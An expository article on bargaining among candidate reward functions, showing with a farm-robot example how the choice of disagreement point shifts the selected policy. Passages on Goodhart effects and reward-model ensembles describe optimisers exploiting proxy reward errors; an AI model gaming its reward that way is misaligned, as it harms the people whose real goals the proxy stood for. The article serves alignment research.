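# Choosing the disagreement point when bargaining among candidate reward functions

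## What it means to bargain among candidate reward functions

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an artificial agent does or brings about. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, searches for the policy (the agent's full rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. Designers seldom know how to write a reward function that captures everything they want. They can instead supply evidence such as examples, ratings or demonstrations, but this evidence usually fits several reward functions, so someone must choose a policy without knowing which reward function is right.

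Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out how two rational people should share the benefits of cooperating. One proposal puts reward functions in the place of the people and picks the policy that maximises a product of their gains. Each gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what a party gets if the talks fail. When two people haggle over a house, the buyer's fallback is to keep the money and the seller's is to keep the house. Reward functions have no such fallback, yet the chosen policy can depend heavily on where the disagreement point is set.

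### How one record fits several reward functions

In the podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A reward function based on the face and one based on the text fit these pictures equally well. They give different rewards once the AI can change the text, because it can then write "happy" under an unsmiling face. Armstrong suggests that at that point the AI should generate several candidates for what its reward information meant. The number of candidates depends on what the AI sees later. If the training images show one zero above another, a person notices two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit could also be used to classify the images.

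Watching people act does not settle the matter either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) models behaviour as the output of a planning method applied to a reward function. Its first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planning method produces that behaviour from that reward function. So without assumptions about how people plan, their behaviour rules out no reward function. The problem also occurs with language models. Developers often train these using a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards during alignment, when the answers drift away from that data.

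A candidate reward function, or candidate, is any reward function that fits the available evidence. A candidate's credence is the probability that it is the right one. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) lists three kinds of evidence that can narrow the set of candidates: limits a user states in advance, answers to questions, and observed behaviour.

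Suppose a robot looks after a farm and learns its reward function from past seasons, in which its operators approved when it cleared pests from thriving fields. One candidate, R1, counts insects killed, and another, R2, measures the health of the farm. The two rose together throughout those seasons, so the robot gives each a credence of one half. It then acquires a sprayer that can kill every insect on the land. Using the sprayer would score very high under R1 and very low under R2.

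| Policy | R1 (insects killed) | R2 (health of the farm) | Average | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spray everything | 10 | −1000 | −495 | −1000 |
| B, natural predators only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C, targeted spraying | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current routine | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 1 |

The robot may also use a lottery, which selects a policy at random with fixed probabilities. For instance, a coin toss between B and C has an expected value of 2 under R1 and 8.5 under R2.

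### Averaging and the Goodhart effect

The standard response to uncertainty is to weight each candidate's value by its credence and add the results. On the farm this picks C, with an expected value of 5.5, which is a sensible answer here. But *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out a weakness in the method. Planning for the expected value over many reward functions is the same as planning for their mean, so the agent pursues that mean as hard as if it were certain of it.

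A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising hard for a slightly wrong reward function keeps raising the score on that function while making the outcome people wanted worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They generated a "true" reward function and a series of proxies at varying distances from it, then recorded the true reward as they optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically. The behaviours open to an agent form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves along its surface in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first, that direction usually raises the true reward too, but later the only directions that still raise the proxy may lower the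 true reward.

Averaging over candidates removes part of this problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, their independent errors cancel, but if they share a bias, the result converges on the policy that suits the biased mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, in practice, groups of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because every member made similar mistakes. Comparing the members with one another cannot measure an error they all share. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), measuring it requires information from outside the group.

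When the uncertainty does cover what matters, averaging can work rather well. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines a robot crossing a grid to reach a flag, with a penalty of 1 per turn and 100 for running over a baby. The robot spares the baby but crushes the vases. Suppose it instead treats the baby as one example of the things people value, and assumes that about one in six unfamiliar objects also matters and carries a penalty of 10. Its best route then takes 9 turns and runs over two objects, for an expected total of about −12.3. If it learns that people habitually underestimate how many things they care about, and raises its estimate to one in three, it will risk only one object. Averaging works only if the list of candidates is wide enough. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* points out that if every candidate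 is a function of world GDP and human survival, no weighting of them will protect human happiness.

Averages also depend on units, and the training record doesn't determine how many points of farm health one point of dead insects is worth. Halving all the R1 values is only a change in notation, since it leaves R1's ranking of every policy and lottery unchanged. But it lowers C's average to 4.5 while B's stays at 5, so the robot switches from C to B.

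### The minimum, the soft-minimum and over-conservatism

A more cautious rule scores each policy by its lowest value under any candidate. On the farm, the best choice under this rule is also almost exactly C. With lotteries allowed, it is C with probability 99.7% and A with probability 0.3%, which makes the two values equal, at about 4.02.

The soft-minimum is a smooth version of this rule. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it for language models by imagining an adversary who may shift probability towards the pessimistic reward estimates, at a price. For a policy π with value V<sub>i</sub>(π) under candidate i, and credences p<sub>i</sub>, their formula becomes

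$$-\beta \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-V_i(\pi)/\beta}$$

The number β sets the penalty the adversary faces for moving. When β is very large, the adversary can hardly move and the formula returns the plain average; as β approaches zero, it returns the hard minimum. Averaging therefore assumes that the spread among candidates does not matter, while taking the minimum assumes error in the worst possible direction. Among the five farm policies, C has the highest soft-minimum at every β, so the choice of assumption does not affect which policy ranks first.

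As evidence for this kind of caution, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites experiments in which conservative ways of combining reward models substantially reduced overoptimisation, most of all when the training labels were noisy. The drawback is that a robot can be over-conservative, rejecting beneficial policies because one candidate gives them a low or uncertain score. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the fact that maximising the minimum always means planning against the worst reward function in the set. If the farm example had a third candidate, however improbable, that gave 0 to inaction and −1 to everything else, the robot would do nothing, because the hard minimum ignores credences.

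A larger set of candidates makes the problem worse. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that moves between two states, with one candidate rewarding time in each. No policy does better than alternating, which forfeits half of the attainable value under both candidates. The minimum also doesn't account for rates of exchange. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes an agent that, once one safeguarded quantity has dropped below zero, would sacrifice any amount of other value for a tiny chance of raising it again. The essay argues that designers who know enough to say why a minimum is safer in some situation could put that knowledge into the average and keep the ability to trade off.

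### When an extreme policy is the right one

A policy that serves one candidate and ignores another need not be a mistake, as an example from Armstrong shows. A robot lives on a row of three squares. One candidate gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left square, the other gives 1 for each turn on the right square, and the credences are 50.1% and 49.9%. Averaging the candidates by credence sends the robot left for good, which looks like a gross overreaction to a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

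But ex ante, before anyone knows which candidate will be slightly more likely, both candidates do better under a rule that sends the robot to the likelier end and keeps it there. Each then has an even chance of a reward on every turn, or an expected half a point per turn. If the robot instead walks back and forth to be fair, it spends half its time on the middle square, and each candidate gets a quarter of a point per turn. Longer stays at each end narrow the gap but never close it. The losing candidate does worse from the robot going to one end only ex post, once the credences are known.

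The argument holds only if each candidate is equally likely to be the favourite. This condition fails if the learning process favours simple reward functions, because what people want is probably complicated and will tend to start with less weight. It also fails if one candidate is much easier to satisfy than the others, because an agent that averages over the candidates then puts most of its effort into the easy one. Rescaling the candidates helps only with the second problem.

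The example also depends on compromise offering no gain. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand candidate and 0.5 under the right-hand one, together with its mirror image. The average on the new square is 0.60, against 0.50 at the far left, so an averaging robot already settles there. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. If each further turn on a square yields slightly less reward than the one before, and the robot discounts the future, its best policy is to keep returning to both ends forever, for any non-zero credences.

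These cases differ in the shape of the frontier. A policy is efficient if no other policy or lottery improves on it for one candidate without loss to another, and the efficient policies form the frontier. When candidates only compete, the frontier is a straight line between the extremes, and the points in the middle are lotteries over those extremes. When the frontier bulges outwards, some policy in the middle beats every such lottery.

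The farm's frontier runs from B to C to A, and C lies far outside the straight line between A and B. A lottery between A and B that matches C's 4 under R1 has an expected value of −394 under R2, where C scores 7. This is why averaging selects C for any credence in R1 between 43% and 99.4%. No single policy in the table beats the current routine under both reward functions, but the routine still lies inside the frontier, because choosing B with probability 3/4 and C otherwise gives the same 1 under R1 and a higher 9.25 under R2.

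### The Nash bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set out the form of bargaining that suits this problem. Their subject is a person torn between moral theories, with each theory standing in for a bargainer, but the mathematics carries over to reward functions unchanged. The ingredients are a set of policies and all lotteries over them, the candidates, their credences, and a disagreement point d, which lists one value d<sub>i</sub> for each candidate. A policy's gain under candidate i is V<sub>i</sub>(π) − d<sub>i</sub>. The bargain considers only policies with no negative gain and picks the one with the largest Nash product:

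$$\prod_i \bigl(V_i(\pi) - d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

If the farm robot measures gains from (0, 0), the product for policy C is 4<sup>0.5</sup> × 7<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 5.3. The product for policy B is zero because it gains nothing under R1. Using credences as exponents gives likelier candidates more influence, and listing the same candidate twice, with its credence divided between the copies, changes nothing.

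Nash's own version has two parties and no exponents. He derived it from conditions that a fair settlement ought to meet:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an outcome if another is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible gains looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- Invariance to scale: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the outcome.
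- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they still choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

The proof that only the product meets all four conditions starts by choosing units so that the point with the highest product of gains is (1, 1). No available point can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a higher product than (1, 1). The available points therefore all lie within a larger, symmetric set that has (1, 1) on its edge. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the original set. Using unequal credences deliberately gives up symmetry but keeps the other three conditions.

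The main attraction of bargaining is that its outcome doesn't depend on the scale of each reward function. Halving R1's values changed the choice under averaging from C to B, but it doesn't change the bargaining outcome, provided that R1's entry in the disagreement point is also halved. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach to moral uncertainty partly because it needs no common scale. They also think it avoids fanaticism, in which a very improbable theory determines the decision because the values it assigns are enormous.

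Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less keen on the Nash bargain. They find it somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, but not immune, and some disagreement points bring the problem back. They criticize how it handles risk, because the Nash product uses only expected values and so treats a coin toss between two extremes the same as a dependable compromise with the same expected values. Few people who like compromise would accept the coin toss as a substitute. They also object that the verdict can change when one large decision is split into two small ones. They tentatively conclude that it is better to put the theories on a comparable scale and then average them.

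### Why no fact fixes the disagreement point

All four of Nash's conditions take the disagreement point as given. He assigned the number zero to the case in which the two people do not cooperate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that there is no such case for theories, because theories bargain only metaphorically. There is no actual negotiation to break down, and no obvious empirical fact determines what would happen without agreement. They conclude that one must simply choose a disagreement point with which the whole method gives satisfactory results.

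Bargaining theory gives no reason to treat standing still as the farm robot's natural fallback. We can describe what happens to the farm if the robot stands still, but we can also describe what happens if it carries on with its current routine. Neither description is about a failed agreement between R1 and R2, so the reasons for choosing either outcome as the disagreement point have to come from outside the theory.

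Machine-learning researchers who use Nash's product have chosen the disagreement point in different ways. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), on combining parts of a neural network, describes a framework that sets it at zero, meaning no change to the network's parameters. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the training objectives compete and uses the resulting equilibrium as the disagreement point. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) mentions work that subtracts each reward function's minimum. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes that a designer must specify the disagreement point but usually leaves it implicit.

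For an agent with several candidate reward functions, four options stand out:

- The inaction point takes the values that result if the agent does nothing.
- The status-quo point takes the values of the agent's current, trained or demonstrated behaviour.
- The worst-outcome point gives each candidate its own lowest value over a stated set of policies.
- The random-dictator point takes the expected values of drawing one candidate, with its credence as the probability, and following that candidate's favourite policy.

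In the farm robot example, averaging always selects C, and the minimum selects it with probability 99.7%. So if a bargain over the same values gives appreciable weight to A (spraying everything), the disagreement point is the reason.

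## How the disagreement point changes the chosen policy

The policy that maximises the Nash product also maximises a weighted sum of the candidates' values, where each candidate's weight is its credence divided by its gain over the disagreement point. Moving the disagreement point changes the gains and therefore the weights.

### Credence divided by gain

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum without moving its maximum:

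$$\sum_i p_i \log\bigl(V_i(\pi) - d_i\bigr)$$

Let π* be the policy that maximises this sum, and let g<sub>i</sub> be candidate i's gain there. Assume that at least one policy gives every candidate a positive gain, so that every g<sub>i</sub> is positive. Now replace π* with a lottery that follows some other policy π with a small probability t and follows π* otherwise. A small change in a gain changes its logarithm by the change divided by the gain, so the sum changes by about

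$$t\sum_i \frac{p_i}{g_i}\bigl(V_i(\pi)-V_i(\pi^*)\bigr)$$

This can't be positive, because π* is already the best choice. So no policy has a higher weighted sum than π* when candidate i has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{g_i}$$

The converse also holds because the logarithm is concave. A policy that maximises the weighted sum with weights taken from its own gains is the bargain, which gives a quick way to check an answer. On the farm, with gains measured from (0, 0), policy C (targeted spraying) gains 4 on R1 and 7 on R2, so the weights are 0.125 and 0.071. With these weights, C scores 1.00, B (natural predators only) 0.71, the current routine 0.70 and A (spraying everything) about −70, so C is the bargain.

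Under this formula, the bargain compares percentage changes in the candidates' gains. Switching from C to B would raise R2's gain by 43% and cut R1's by 100%, so at equal credences the robot stays with C. A candidate with a gain close to zero has a very large weight, because a small loss is a large percentage of its gain. A candidate at zero has a veto over any further loss, because the bargain excludes policies with negative gains. A candidate far above its disagreement value has little weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same effect among people, where a party that stands to gain little from an agreement is in the stronger position.

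The inequality also guarantees that the bargain gives each candidate i at least p<sub>i</sub> times its largest gain among the policies that leave no candidate with a negative gain. But if the disagreement point is low enough, this guarantee is compatible with terrible outcomes.

Averaging can reach the same policies as bargaining, but the weights come from a different place. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate, notes that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum. Treutlein gives an example with four outcomes, worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2) to two players. Both players' values have the same variance, so adding them after equalising their variances selects (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than at (0, 0). Bargaining with (0, 0) as the disagreement point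 selects (0, 0). If the players are people, that is a good reason to prefer bargaining, since the first player would refuse (−1, 3). If they are candidate reward functions, nobody is there to refuse, and choosing (0, 0) gives up 3 points under one candidate to save 1 under the other.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, rescales the candidates so that every gain over the disagreement point equals 1 at the bargain. The weights are then the credences, and the bargain maximises the credence-weighted average of the gains, which is 1. No policy can lift every gain above 1, because the average would then exceed 1, so on this scale the bargain also maximises the smallest gain. (Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining*, credits Shapley with making this link in 1969.) Both objectives need a common scale, but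 the weighted average also needs probabilities, while the minimum needs zero points, which the disagreement point supplies. Garrabrant has no independent source for the scale, but the Nash bargain produces one from the probabilities and the zero points. Choosing a disagreement point is therefore an indirect way of choosing the exchange rate between reward functions.

Software may not preserve the veto. The logarithm is undefined when a gain is zero or negative, which can happen during training. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* therefore replaces each gain g with a smooth function that is always positive, and minimises the negative of

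$$\sum_i \log\Bigl(\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log\bigl(1+e^{\kappa g_i}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

For large gains this is almost the ordinary formula, but it behaves differently near zero. Differentiating it shows that no objective's weight can exceed κ, which is 5 in the experiments, and that the weight approaches zero once the gain is so far below zero that the small constant ε dominates. So a candidate that falls slightly below its disagreement value has limited weight instead of a veto, and one that falls far below has almost no influence.

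Bargaining over each training step doesn't guarantee that every objective improves in the long run either. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems, using nine established ways of combining the three rewards. One was Nash-MTL, a bargaining method that uses "no parameter update" as its disagreement point. With one small model, it improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, as most of the other methods did. With another, it improved all three. Because the disagreement point resets to the current parameters at every step, accuracy can fall below its earlier peak.

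### Dividing ten hours

The simplest frontier is a straight line. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and each of two candidates counts the hours spent on one of them. An hour moved from one task to the other costs one candidate exactly what it gives the other, so the robot is content with a split only if the two weights are equal. The gains must then be in proportion to the credences. They add up to 10 − d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>, which gives

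$$u_1 = d_1 + p_1(10 - d_1 - d_2)$$

where u<sub>1</sub> is the number of hours for the first task. Each candidate gets its disagreement value, and the credences divide whatever is left. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 10, the robot takes the nearer end.

With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the tasks get 5 hours each. Raising d<sub>1</sub> to 4 changes the split to 7/3. In general, raising d<sub>1</sub> by one hour gives the first task 1 − p<sub>1</sub> more hours, so a higher disagreement value has a larger effect for a less likely candidate. If a candidate has a credence of 10%, its task gets 1 hour when the disagreement point is (0, 0), but 6.4 hours when its disagreement value is 6 and the other's is still 0.

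### Near and distant points

The next table shows the hours for the first task when the disagreement point is close to the frontier, at zero, or far from the frontier. The far point might be a fire that both candidate reward functions score at −100.

| Disagreement point | Credences 50/50 | Credences 60/40 | Credences 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.9, 4.9) | 5 | 5.02 | 5.08 |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 6 | 9 |
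| (−100, −100) | 5 | 10 | 10 |

When the disagreement point is near the frontier, bargaining behaves much like maximising the smallest gain. If the point is exactly on the frontier, any other policy leaves some candidate with a negative gain, so both methods return the point itself, whatever the credences. If it is just inside the frontier, only a small range of policies gives every candidate a gain, so the credences have little effect on the choice. On the farm, (1, 9) is such a point, and the bargain there is a lottery between B and C. Raising R1's credence from 50% to 90% increases the chance of C only from 29% to 33%, whereas averaging selects C outright at both credences.

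A distant point makes the bargain behave like a fixed weighted sum. Suppose the point moves away so that its distance below the available values is roughly t × k<sub>i</sub> for candidate i, with t growing and the k<sub>i</sub> fixed. The differences between policies become tiny compared with these distances, and over such a small range the logarithm is nearly a straight line. The bargain then ranks policies by

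$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{k_i}\,V_i(\pi)$$

Each candidate's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the disagreement point. If the distances are equal, this is ordinary averaging, and a small lead in credence is enough for one candidate to get all ten hours. If they are unequal, their ratio acts as an exchange rate between the reward functions. In the farm example, a distant disagreement point selects C if it is equally far away under R1 and R2, A if it is a thousand times further away under R2, and B if it is a hundred times further away under R1. A designer who picks a distant point to be safe therefore has to justify the ratio of the distances, which is as hard as putting the reward functions on a common scale.

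In the first column of the table, distance does not change the chosen policy. All three disagreement points lie on one line through (5, 5), and moving along this line multiplies both gains by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this property as the main condition in a definition of the Nash solution, requiring that the solution stay the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. Distance does change the sensitivity to credences.

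### Raising one candidate's disagreement value

In the ten-hour example, a higher d<sub>1</sub> never reduces the first task's hours. The same pattern holds for any set of policies and lotteries. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) shows that when one party's disagreement value rises and everything else stays fixed, that party does at least as well as before under the best-known bargaining solutions, including Nash's.

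With two candidates, raising one's disagreement payoff can't benefit the other, because the bargain is efficient both before and after the change. With three or more, another candidate can gain, so the Nash solution fails the stronger condition that nobody else gains, as Bossert (1994) notes in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*.

Suppose three equally likely candidates score how the robot divides its ten hours between tasks X and Y. The first two count hours on task X and the third counts hours on task Y. If the fallback has a value of 0 under every candidate, task X gets 6.67 hours. If the fallback has a value of 2 under the first candidate instead, task X gets 7.06 hours, which also raises the second candidate's score although its disagreement value has not changed. The second candidate's score still rises above 6.67 if its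 own disagreement value falls to −0.5, since a disagreement point of (2, −0.5, 0) gives task X exactly 7 hours. So a designer who raises one entry to protect one candidate may also be favoring the others that agree with it.

### Two policies and the random dictator

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt analyze a case with two candidates and two policies, where each candidate ranks a different policy higher and the robot may use lotteries. In their first proposition, each candidate's disagreement value is the value it assigns to the policy it ranks lower. The bargain is then the random-dictator lottery, which selects each candidate's higher-ranked policy with probability equal to the credence in that candidate.

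The ten-hour formula explains why. If each candidate is rescaled so that its worse policy is worth 0 and its better one 1, the lotteries form a straight line on which the two values add up to 1, and the formula gives u<sub>1</sub> = p<sub>1</sub>. This rescaling removes all information about how much is at stake. If A and C were the only policies on the farm, the disagreement point would be (4, −1000) and the robot would toss a coin between them, although A is 6 points better than C under R1 and 1,007 points worse under R2.

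Their third proposition covers every other disagreement point. Consider the straight line through the two policies, extended or shortened so that each end is where one candidate's gain reaches zero, and the point that divides this line according to the credences. If a lottery between the two policies reaches that point, it is the bargain. Otherwise the bargain is the policy nearer to the point, because the Nash product rises steadily towards the point from both sides.

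### The farm robot under different values of d<sub>2</sub>

The full farm example has a frontier made of two straight pieces, from B to C and from C to A. Keep R1's disagreement value at 0 and let R2's, d<sub>2</sub>, vary. On the second piece, a lottery that gives A a chance of q and C the rest has gains of 4 + 6q under R1 and 7 − 1007q − d<sub>2</sub> under R2. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives

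$$q = \frac{6(7-d_2)-4028}{12084}$$

A's probability is 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. On the first piece, the same calculation gives C a probability of (10 − d<sub>2</sub>)/6 when d<sub>2</sub> is between 4 and 10, and gives B the rest.

| d<sub>2</sub> | Chosen policy | Expected R1 | Expected R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | B 83%, C 17% | 0.67 | 9.5 |
| 7 | B 50%, C 50% | 2 | 8.5 |
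| from 4 down to −664 | C | 4 | 7 |
| −1000 | C 83%, A 17% | 5 | −161 |
| −2000 | C 34%, A 66% | 8 | −661 |
| below about −2678 | A | 10 | −1000 |

The robot's credences stay at one half throughout, and its beliefs about what each policy does don't change either, so the chosen policy changes only because the weights do. Averaging stops choosing C at a credence of 99.4% in R1, which corresponds to a weight on R1 about 168 times the weight on R2. At policy C, the bargain's weight on R1 is (7 − d<sub>2</sub>)/4 times its weight on R2. This ratio reaches 168 when d<sub>2</sub> is about −664. Below that, the chance of A rises by one percentage point for every 20 points that d<sub>2</sub> falls.

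The chosen policy stays at C over a long stretch because the frontier has a sharp corner there. On a straight frontier, almost any movement of the disagreement point changes the split, but a corner is the best policy for a range of weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The bargain selects the middle option for every credence between 0.3 and 0.7. The exact disagreement point therefore matters more when the robot has no good compromise policy.

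The width of the safe range depends on how low A scores under R2. With d<sub>1</sub> at 0, the chosen policy becomes a gamble once R2's disagreement value is more than two thirds of the way down from C's R2 score to A's. If A scored −100 under R2 instead of −1000, the threshold would be about −64. So whether a fixed disagreement value such as −100 leads to a gamble depends on the set of policies.

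### When an unlikely candidate gets its favourite

A very low credence does not prevent this. Let candidate L have a low credence and policy ℓ as its favourite, and let candidate H have a high credence and policy h as its favourite. If these are the only two policies, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the bargain selects ℓ outright when

$$\frac{p_L}{p_H} > \frac{V_H(h)-V_H(\ell)}{V_H(\ell)-d_H}\cdot\frac{V_L(\ell)-d_L}{V_L(\ell)-V_L(h)}$$

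This follows from the weight formula. The first fraction on the right is H's loss from ℓ instead of h, divided by H's remaining gain under ℓ. Lowering d<sub>H</sub> makes this fraction arbitrarily small, and raising d<sub>L</sub> shrinks the second fraction. The unlikely candidate therefore wins when the disagreement point is very bad for the likely candidate and fairly good for the unlikely one.

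In the farm example, suppose R1 has a credence of only 1%. With d<sub>1</sub> at 0, the robot sprays everything once d<sub>2</sub> falls below about −167,000. That value is extreme, but the bargaining method allows it, and a designer who has not checked the scale of a learned reward function could enter one like it by mistake.

A high disagreement value for the unlikely candidate can have a similar effect even when the inequality doesn't hold. If d<sub>1</sub> is 9 and d<sub>2</sub> is −2000, any lottery worth at least d<sub>1</sub> under R1 must give A a probability of at least 83%, because C is worth only 4 under R1. This minimum doesn't depend on the credence in R1.

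Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real moral dilemmas meet their condition. They add that the result is unsurprising in bargaining terms, because the likely theory has a very weak position, but that this does not excuse it. The same reply applies to reward functions. R2's weak position on the farm comes entirely from a number that the designer chose, so it is no evidence against R2.

### Why the point must be an outcome

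Changing the zero or unit of a candidate's values leaves the chosen policy the same only if the disagreement point changes with them. In the ten-hour example with equal credences, suppose the designer adds 100 to the first candidate's values. If d<sub>1</sub> is the value of an outcome, such as the robot staying in its shed, it also rises from 0 to 100. The gains don't change, so the split is still 5/5.

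If d<sub>1</sub> is stored as the number 0 in a settings file, it stays at 0. The first candidate then seems to gain at least 100 even when its task gets no time. The formula gives a value of 0 + 0.5 × 110 = 55, but the lowest available value is 100, so the robot chooses 100 and the split becomes 0/10.

Changing units causes the same problem. Suppose d<sub>1</sub> is 2 hours, which gives a 6/4 split, and the designer switches to measuring the first task in tenths of an hour. If the disagreement value stays at 2, it now means 12 minutes, and the first task gets 5.1 hours instead of 6.

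Shifts like the added 100 are routine in reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán describes reward shaping, in which designers speed up learning by adding a term to each step's reward that depends on how promising the old and new states are. Over a whole run, the values assigned to the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If each state's value is minus its distance to a goal, and a robot starts 100 metres away and finishes at the goal, shaping adds exactly 100 to its total reward. This leaves the ranking of policies from that start unchanged, so a designer may well shape one candidate and not the others. If the disagreement value is a bare number, doing so could remove all of that candidate's influence.

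The remedy is to define each entry of the disagreement point as a candidate's value for a stated outcome, and to recompute it whenever the reward function changes. The outcome can differ between candidates, as it may for the worst-outcome point. That point still moves correctly when the units change, although it can also move when someone adds a policy.

### Other bargaining solutions

Using a different bargaining rule does not remove the dependence on the disagreement point. Two alternatives to Nash's product are well known:

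- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution finds each candidate's largest possible gain among policies that leave no gain negative, and gives every candidate the same fraction of it. On a graph, it is where the frontier meets the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, at which every candidate would have its largest gain.
- The egalitarian solution gives every candidate the same gain, as large as possible.

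In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) asked whether an observer who doesn't know the bargainers' utility functions could tell from past divisions of money which rule they had followed. If the disagreement point is always the same and treats the parties symmetrically, the observer can't distinguish between the Nash solution, the egalitarian solution and maximising a sum. On the farm, the values are known and R2's disagreement value varies, so the rules are easy to tell apart. The table gives the chance of A with d<sub>1</sub> at 0 and equal credences.

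| d<sub>2</sub> | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| −100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| −1000 | 17% | 37% | 99% |
| −2000 | 66% | 54% | 100% |
| −3000 | 100% | 64% | 100% |

The Nash solution gives A no chance over the widest range of disagreement points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts giving A some chance when d<sub>2</sub> falls to about −38, because a lower d<sub>2</sub> immediately allows more spraying and so raises R1's largest possible gain. The chance of A then climbs slowly and never quite reaches 100%. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) use the rule to choose among engineering designs and warn that it depends strongly on the disagreement point.

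Both alternatives have other drawbacks for an agent with uncertain rewards. Binois and colleagues assume that all objectives are equally important, and write that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would be useless otherwise, so credences have no natural place in it. The egalitarian solution has weighted versions, which fix the ratios between the gains, but Bossert points out that the rule only makes sense if the parties' gains can be compared directly. In the farm example, with the disagreement point at (0, 0), multiplying R1 by 100 changes the egalitarian choice from C with near certainty to B with 98% probability.

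## Inaction as the disagreement point

On the farm, an idle robot scores 0 under both candidates, so the inaction point is (0, 0) and bargaining selects C (targeted spraying) with certainty. This result depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning and on idleness causing no great harm under either candidate.

Researchers who study side effects faced a similar choice. A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings without needing to, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. One remedy is to make the agent pay for every departure from a baseline, a state of the world that serves as the standard of comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

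$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the actual state s and the baseline state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### What counts as doing nothing

Most of this research uses one of three baselines:

- The starting state freezes the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had only ever taken a no-op, an action that does nothing.
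- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with a no-op. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it.

In bargaining, the disagreement point can consist of the candidate reward functions' values for a world that never changes, or their values for a simulated run in which the agent takes no-ops until the end of the period that matters. In the stepwise version, the agent computes a new disagreement point at every step from its current state.

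Freezing the starting state and letting people carry on without the agent can have very different values. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one best square and one worst square. People have already brought the world close to the best square, and without an agent they move it one step closer about four times out of five. In this example, freezing the starting state is worth about 4.1, while letting people carry on is worth about 7.8.

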